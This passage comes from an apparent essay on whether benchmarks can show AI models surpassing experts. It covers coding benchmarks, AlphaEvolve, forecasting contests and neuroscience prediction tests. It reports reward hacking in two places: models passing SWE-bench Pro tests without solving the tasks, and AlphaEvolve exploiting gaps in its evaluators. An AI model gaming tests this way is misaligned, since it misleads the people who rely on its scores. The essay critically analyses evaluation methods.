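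Tests that reject correct programs make models look worse than they are. For anyone trying to establish superhuman knowledge, a test that accepts a wrong program is the greater danger. Such tests were less common in SWE-bench Pro. The agents found that weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks, while the engineers found this in 9.4%.

### Passing without doing the task

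Models sometimes pass a test without doing what the task asks, and the scores on SWE-bench Pro suggest that some did so there. By the engineers' figures, not counting tasks with weak tests, 24.7% of the benchmark has tests or instructions that should make most good solutions fail. A model that passed only the remaining tasks would score about 75%, or about 77% by the agents' figures. The best model had reached 80.3%.

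So this model probably passed at least 4–5% of the tasks despite their flaws. It may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, which would be legitimate, or it may have seen the answer before. OpenAI found evidence that models had seen answers before in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

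Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, stopped using SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had passed without solving the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Unpublished tests are harder to exploit, though a model can still take advantage of gaps in them.

### Would the project accept the code?

A program can pass every test and still be unfit for use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and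 they did not know which changes were human-written.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR counted that rate as 100%, so a model whose work they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

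Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem, and only these show that a wrong program passed the tests. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

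In an earlier, smaller comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks. Reviews by maintainers who didn't know who wrote the code are more convincing, but they aren't ground truth, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the code that their own projects had accepted.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented case of code surpassing human records is AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Wei used as an example of overfitting to a single problem. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how a person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. The system then repeats four steps.

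1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database stores the result, and good programs become material for later prompts.

The first version used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. The database also keeps a variety of programs so that the system doesn't just keep refining a single idea.

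For many problems, the evolving program is a search program, not the answer itself, and it gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One suggestion from the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Novikov and colleagues found that programs good at making large early gains were often replaced by ones better at fine adjustments.

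### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. To see how this can work, write *a₁₁*, *a₁₂* and so on for the entries of the first matrix, and likewise with *b* for the second. The top-right entry of the product should be *a₁₁b₁₂* + *a₁₂b₂₂*. Two of Strassen's seven products are

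*p₁* = *a₁₁*(*b₁₂* − *b₂₂*)

*p₂* = (*a₁₁* + *a₁₂*)*b₂₂*.

When you add *p₁* and *p₂*, the two *a₁₁b₂₂* terms cancel, leaving *a₁₁b₁₂* + *a₁₂b₂₂*. The method saves a multiplication by reusing *p₁* and *p₂* for other entries.

Strassen's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. You can split a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and apply the method twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because you can keep splitting them into blocks. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times over, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

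AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix and matched it for others, as these examples show:

| Matrices | Usual method | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 93 |

The check on these results combines a score with a specification that covers every input. The search programs work with decimals, so the evaluator rounds each coefficient to a whole or half number to make the method exact. Anyone can then multiply out the 48 products and compare the resulting 4,096 coefficients with the definition of matrix multiplication, which requires 64 of them to equal one and the rest zero. If they all match, the method is right for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

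The record is narrower than it sounds. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm in this setting. They note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods don't work on matrices split into blocks. An earlier AI system had needed only 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices with 48 multiplications needed complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed them by rewriting the method in different coordinates, which leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. The paper also mentions that someone else had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*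 (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) adds that the earlier method can't do without complex numbers, and gives a version of the 48-multiplication method with smaller rounding errors. The theorem still holds, but AlphaEvolve's claim to have found it first is weaker than it looked.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, beat it on several, and fell short on others. Novikov and colleagues had reported similar results on more than 50 problems, with about 75% matched and 20% improved. Some of the gains were tiny. One new record, which may not interest many mathematicians, lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

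The more ambitious experiments asked for a program that works for every size of a problem. One concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a space with only finitely many points. If each of three coordinates can take *p* values, where *p* is a prime number, the space has *p*³ points. The goal is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with at most

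*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same two leading terms, so the improvement is slight.

The evaluator had tested the construction only on a sample of primes. Another Google system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof for all primes, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also found that the four-dimensional construction was close to one in an existing paper, which they hadn't given AlphaEvolve.

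Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited gaps in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator may check that a function is positive only at selected points when the problem requires it to be positive everywhere. Until someone checks the answer more strictly, a high score is weak evidence that the system has solved the real problem.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

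In July 2026, Anthropic reported cryptographic weaknesses found with Claude. Such claims can be checked well by running the attacks. Cryptography is supposed to stop anyone without a secret key from, for example, reading a message. A second team can choose a new key, keep it secret, and see whether the claimed attack succeeds. Luck would not explain a success, since the chance of guessing a 128-bit key is about 1 in 10³⁸.

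A system that has passed a thousand tests may still fail, and one successful attack is enough to prove that it can. When an attack would take too long to run in full, researchers can run it against a smaller version of the system, but they need a mathematical argument to extend the result to the real one.

As with open problems in mathematics, a working attack on a cryptographic design is good evidence that a model knows more than experts only if cryptographers had seriously tried to break it.

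### How much comes from the model?

Records like AlphaEvolve's may come from a good scorer and a lot of search, with little new knowledge in the language model. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as "a sophisticated search algorithm". Most of the candidates never pass through the model, because the programs it writes try them. On one fairly simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total.

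*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. This suggests that the results don't depend on knowledge unique to Google's models. But CodeEvolve's developers could see from AlphaEvolve's results what was achievable, which can make a problem much easier.

Georgiev and colleagues saw this in an experiment on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. The goal was to leave as many points as possible out of the set, in a plane with *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q* points. When the researchers told it that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, it immediately did much better and eventually matched that figure. For *q* = 10,201, the two figures are roughly 94,000 and a million, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve was evidently capable of the better result,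 but it needed a fact that people had already established, and nobody can give that hint for a problem whose answer is unknown.

People also supply knowledge when they write the instructions and set up the problem. AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the subject wrote its instructions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

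Still, the language model contributes more than random changes would. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one on the simple problem, and it never found the most elaborate Nikodym constructions. Both used the same kind of evaluator, so the stronger model must have made better suggestions. A fuller test would measure what the model adds by comparing it with random edits, using the same evaluator and computing budget.

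The model may mostly be applying human knowledge quickly and without tiring. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that people had missed because of the time and effort involved, and they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. If they are right, AlphaEvolve's records are new truths but weak evidence that the model has a concept experts lack.

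The constructions that work for every size are better candidates because people can reuse them. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions relied on complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction than any previously known. AlphaEvolve gave them a useful starting point, but the reusable idea came partly from the mathematicians.

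## Forecasts: what resolved questions can show about a model's judgement

A forecast can be about an election, next month's inflation rate or the result of a laboratory study that nobody has run yet. The model can't have memorised the answer, because the answer doesn't exist when it makes the forecast. Once the outcome is known, no expert has to judge who was right. But most forecasts are probabilities, while an event either happens or doesn't, so a single outcome is much weaker evidence about a forecast than a proof checker's result is about a proof.

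### The Brier score

Researchers usually score forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

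The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating their true beliefs. Suppose you believe there's a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and you report a probability *p*. You score (1 − *p*)² if it rains and *p*² if it doesn't, so your expected score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². The table compares this with a simpler rule that doesn't square the difference.

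| You report | Expected Brier score | Expected difference without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, your best report is 70%. Under the simpler rule, you would do best by claiming to be certain of rain. In general, if your true belief is *q*, your expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

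Your report affects only the second term, which is zero when you report *q*.

Some researchers instead report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, advise against using it as the main measure. A forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%, so forecasters have no reason to give honest probabilities.

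### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. Of all the events that the forecaster considers 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Resolution is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. (Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known, which is a separate use of the word.)

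Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a papal election among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. One in a hundred becomes pope, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone work out who it will be. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her forecasts are less well calibrated, because one in five of her favourites wins when she had implied one in ten, but they are more useful.

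The Brier score takes account of both qualities. If you group the forecasts by the probability given, the score equals

uncertainty + calibration error − resolution,

where uncertainty is the score you would get by always giving the overall frequency. The first forecaster scores 0.0099, all of it uncertainty. The second scores 0.0099 + 0.0005 − 0.0019 = 0.0085, because her gain in resolution outweighs her calibration error.

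Good resolution is a mark of superforecasters, the small group of people with the best records in forecasting research. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

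### What one outcome can show

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, experts give 40%, and the bank cuts. The cut was 1.75 times as likely on the model's figure as on the experts'. If you considered the two figures equally credible beforehand, you should now be only about 64% confident in the model's. If the bank had left rates alone, you should have favoured the experts' figure by two to one.

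The cut doesn't show that 70% was right. A forecast of 95% would have scored better, and nobody can rerun March many times to see how often the bank would have cut.

A long record is better evidence, but only about the average. If a model gives 70% to each of 500 events and about 350 of them happen, it is well calibrated at 70%. But perhaps the best available information would have supported 90% for half of those events and 50% for the other half. About 350 would still have happened, but every forecast would have been 20 points off.

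So a good record shows that a forecaster's judgement is good on average for a certain kind of question, but each belief remains uncertain. Researchers also can't tell from the record which forecasts, if any, drew on something experts didn't know.

### How many questions it takes

The best models on one benchmark trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, a gap that the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated at about a year of progress. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a similar true gap of 0.02 between a model and a group of experts answering the same questions.

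For each question, the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, so they are usually much larger than the gap itself. The researcher accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it's real (the power). The usual formula for the number of questions is

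*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 440.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of questions needed quadruples if the gap is halved and falls to a quarter if the standard deviation is halved.

This assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about the same war may all depend on whether there is a ceasefire. If the questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions, or about 1,630.

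According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Some experts suggest treating these misses as a single correlated failure, in which case a long list of wrong forecasts about AI is not much stronger evidence of poor judgement than one wrong forecast.

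### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The AI systems submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

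In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above them in preliminary results.

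If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, since a small test would also fail to find a real gap. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* notes that the superforecasters still ranked first overall. The institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

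The superforecasters also answered different questions from the current AI systems. They made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to this baseline in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals in randomised trials. The objection is fair, but the baseline is already stronger than a typical individual because it is the median of the superforecasters' answers to each question (about eight on average), which cancels out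 some of their errors.

### Bots against professionals

Giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time makes for a fairer comparison. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

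The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The figures come from Metaculus's tournament reports, its *AI forecasting in 2026* and, for the latest season, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
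| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The gap between the bots and the professionals almost disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. About a hundred questions are too few to show whether the bots have since been slightly worse than the professionals, equally good or slightly better. Individual professionals still tend to rank above individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By summer, professionals held the top four places and six of the top ten.

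The most widely reported AI victory came in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. If one entrant in ten had been an AI and skill had played no part, AIs would have taken three or more of the top five places less than 1% of the time. The result is good evidence that these systems are better than the average entrant, but weaker evidence that they are better than the best people, because they were compared only with whoever chose to enter.

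Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such wins to exhibition results. Its author works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the previous Cup. He thinks AI's main advantage is speed, since it can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecaster can win that way without any concept that experts lack. Combining several models cancels errors without adding knowledge, much like the voting among chess players described earlier.

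### Beating the market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 36%. The price combines the judgement of many people with money at stake, so it is a demanding baseline, but an AI that can see the price can copy it.

ForecastBench shows entrants the price for each market question from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, calculates what an entrant would have scored by submitting that price as its forecast. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying would have.

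The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Dominus also tested 527 entrants separately. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses the market price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer than the price entrants saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

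A model that can't beat the market price may still add information to it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster* with a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervisor agent then investigates their disagreements and settles on one probability. A statistical correction moves that probability further from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%.

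On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecaster median and 0.1451 for the median of the general public. Alur and colleagues describe the system and the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market price at 0.1106, but combining the two did better than using the price alone.

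Combining the two forecasts could help only if the system's errors partly cancelled the market's, so the system was doing more than copying the market. It may have had information that traders lacked, or weighed public information better than they did. This comes closer to showing knowledge beyond experts than a good overall score does. However, the sample is effectively smaller than its 1,610 questions, because they come from 322 markets with five forecasting dates each, and all five forecasts for a market depend on the same outcome.

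### When the future leaks into the test

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events without being told the outcome. The AIA Forecaster's results above come from backtests, although the team also reports a modest live test in which the system was highly competitive with market prices. In a backtest, information about the outcome can still reach the model in several ways.

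The choice of questions for a backtest can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

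Search engines also leak information about later events. A researcher can ask for pages from before a certain date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. Even when the dates are correct, the ranking of the results can reveal later events because it uses later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

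A model's training data may also cover events after its official cutoff date. One version of GPT-4o answered that it had no information about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was a month later than the official date, it gave the exact day of the meeting. This could have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit beforehand.

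Alur and colleagues checked 502 search responses by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked later information. Even this low rate could matter, because a system runs many searches for each question and one leak can reveal the answer. After further checks, the researchers concluded that leaks didn't explain their results. Live tests avoid the problem because they ask about events that haven't happened yet.

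### Questions, rulings and lucky winners

Even a live test can mislead if its questions are a poor sample of what people want to know. In one version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, about half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions that researchers generate from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance.

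The mix of questions also affects which forecaster scores better. Suppose half of the questions are toss-ups and the other half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the toss-ups averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better score, but is less useful if the rare events are wars and pandemics.

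Someone then has to decide what happened. The prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings, and when researchers used an AI search tool to settle questions, 1–5% of its answers were wrong. A mistaken ruling can make a confident, correct forecast count as a serious error. If a forecaster gives 99% to an event that happens, it raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.98.

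Contests with many entrants reward luck and risk-taking. Suppose 300 equally skilled people enter, and chance alone gives their average Brier scores a standard deviation of 0.02. The winner's score will typically be almost 0.06 better than their skill alone would produce, which is more than any real gap between superforecasters and recent AI systems.

Entrants can also improve their odds of winning by making worse forecasts. Suppose every question in a contest depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. Honest forecasters answer 50% throughout and score 0.25, where zero is perfect. Two others answer as if opposite parties were certain to win. One of them will score zero and win the contest, while the other will score 1. Paleka and colleagues recount that the winner of a 2022 contest admitted to structuring answers this way, to maximise the chance of winning instead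 of the chance of being right.

Trading profits need the same caution. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. This profit is weaker evidence of skill than if someone had picked out the trader beforehand, because people heard about the trader after the gains. The most convincing evidence would be good results in several separate periods from a system researchers had chosen in advance.

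### Consistency checks

If a question won't resolve for years, researchers can still check whether a model's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 2030 and a 25% chance that they will sign it by 2035. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a treaty signed by 2030 will also have been signed by 2035. Similarly, the chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either event.

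Forecasts that contradict each other are less accurate than they could have been, whatever happens. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and, when asked separately, 60% to the event not happening. One of the two will come true, so its Brier scores, where lower is better, will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it had said 50% both times, they would have added up to 0.50. Researchers can therefore tell that the contradictory forecasts are worse without waiting for the outcome.

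Paleka and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were not very consistent forecasters. By August 2026, Telling the Future described AI forecasters as able to use the rule that probabilities must add up to 100%, but said they still sometimes applied probability incorrectly.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. An astrologer who learned the rules of probability could give consistent forecasts that had nothing to do with what happens. A program could also adjust a model's forecasts until they agreed with one another, without giving the model any new knowledge. Consistency checks can find errors in long-range forecasts, but testing whether the forecasts are accurate requires comparing them with outcomes.

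### Claims that resolve late or never

Many of the most important questions take a long time to resolve. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and two years later only 57 had resolved. In the meantime, forecasters who do better on slower questions get little credit for it.

Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a recession if the government raises a tax. Researchers can score that forecast only if the government raises the tax. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, they would need to ask about 4,400 questions to be able to score 440, the number in the earlier example. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.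 The institute was working on a new test a year later.

A conditional forecast can be right without showing that one thing causes another. A recession may be more likely if the opposition wins the next election, simply because voters turn against the government when the economy is already weak. To learn whether the opposition's policies cause recessions, you would need to know what would have happened if it had lost, which nobody can observe.

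Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the effect of the decision and the range of outcomes. This lets them check even a model's causal forecasts about the game against known results. The game is much simpler than the real world, so the results would mainly show how much accuracy a model loses between ordinary and causal questions.

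Long-range forecasts have no such shortcut. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but the forecasters were human. If researchers asked today's best model for twenty-year forecasts, they would not learn how good its judgement was until the late 2040s, long after people had stopped using it.

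## Experimental science: what predictions and laboratory tests can confirm

Forecasters have to wait for events, but scientists can often get an answer by running an experiment. To check a language model, researchers can ask it to predict an existing laboratory result that it hasn't seen, or ask it for a new hypothesis and then test it.

Testing whether a model can predict existing results requires no new laboratory work, so one test can cover hundreds of experiments. A high score may show that the model predicts better than experts do, but somebody already knew each answer. Testing a model's new hypotheses may reveal something nobody knew, but each hypothesis needs its own materials, equipment and weeks of work, so there are few cases to learn from.

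### Predicting neuroscience results

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. For each abstract, they prepared a second version that changed the result but still read coherently. For instance, if the original said that damage to a brain region slowed rats in a maze, the altered version might say that the rats got faster. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the original.

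The language models didn't write out predictions. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity called perplexity, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*N*),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *pₙ* belongs to the last token. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

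The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, while 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff, were right 63.4% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Among answers from people who rated their expertise on that question in the top fifth, human accuracy rose to 66.2%. Some of the models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

These are scores for individual experts, and a majority vote might do better, as it did among the chess players. If nine experts made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 80% of the time, about the same as the models, though shared mistakes would lower that figure. The result therefore shows only that models beat individual neuroscientists at this task, and leaves open whether they know more than neuroscientists do together.

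The correct abstracts were already in print, so the researchers checked whether the models had memorised them. One check compares a text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early ones were more likely to have circulated as preprints before the models' training ended.

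The compression check is fairly weak. For the models with public training data, it gave similar values to scientific articles inside and outside that data, so it could easily miss an article that a model had read once. The better evidence is that the researchers knew the BrainBench abstracts weren't in these models' training data.

### What a published abstract can settle

Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the opening sentences may hint at it. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they were given only the altered passages, and concluded that the models were combining information from the whole abstract, including the methods. That information may have included such hints. The human experts saw the same hints, so the comparison was fair, but picking the real abstract is easier than predicting a result from a plan written before the experiment.

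BrainBench also treats published findings as correct, and some of them are wrong. A model that had learned what neuroscientists tend to report would do well even on those. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that were trained on scientific text written backwards and still did very well on BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The patterns behind a high score could be facts about brains or habits of the people who write about them.

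Models do much worse when they have to say what happened in an experiment. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has 405 tasks based on recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. The models got 14–26% of them right, and human experts got about 20%. The best models did slightly better than the experts, but neither group's predictions were accurate enough to replace experiments.

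The experts were good at telling which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered hard to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered easy. *SciPredict* found that the models were worse at this. A laboratory could reasonably skip an experiment when an expert is confident, even though the expert's average score is no better than a model's.

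### Blind contests in protein structure

Protein scientists have a better way to run this kind of test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and must submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

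The usual score runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimentally measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to experimental accuracy. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4.

AlphaFold isn't a language model. As Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out, its strength comes from a narrow, specialised dataset that scientists built over decades. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot knows, but researchers could copy the contest's design. Teams submit their predictions before the answers are public, everyone works on the same proteins, and the assessors report failures as well as successes. Predictions like BrainBench's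 would be much more convincing if journals asked for them before publishing a paper.

Even in CASP, the ground truth is a laboratory measurement, which may not match the protein's shape in a cell. Many of the measured structures come from crystals, and packing into a crystal may slightly change a protein's shape. When a prediction and a measured structure disagree about a loose end of the chain, the prediction isn't always wrong.

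### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

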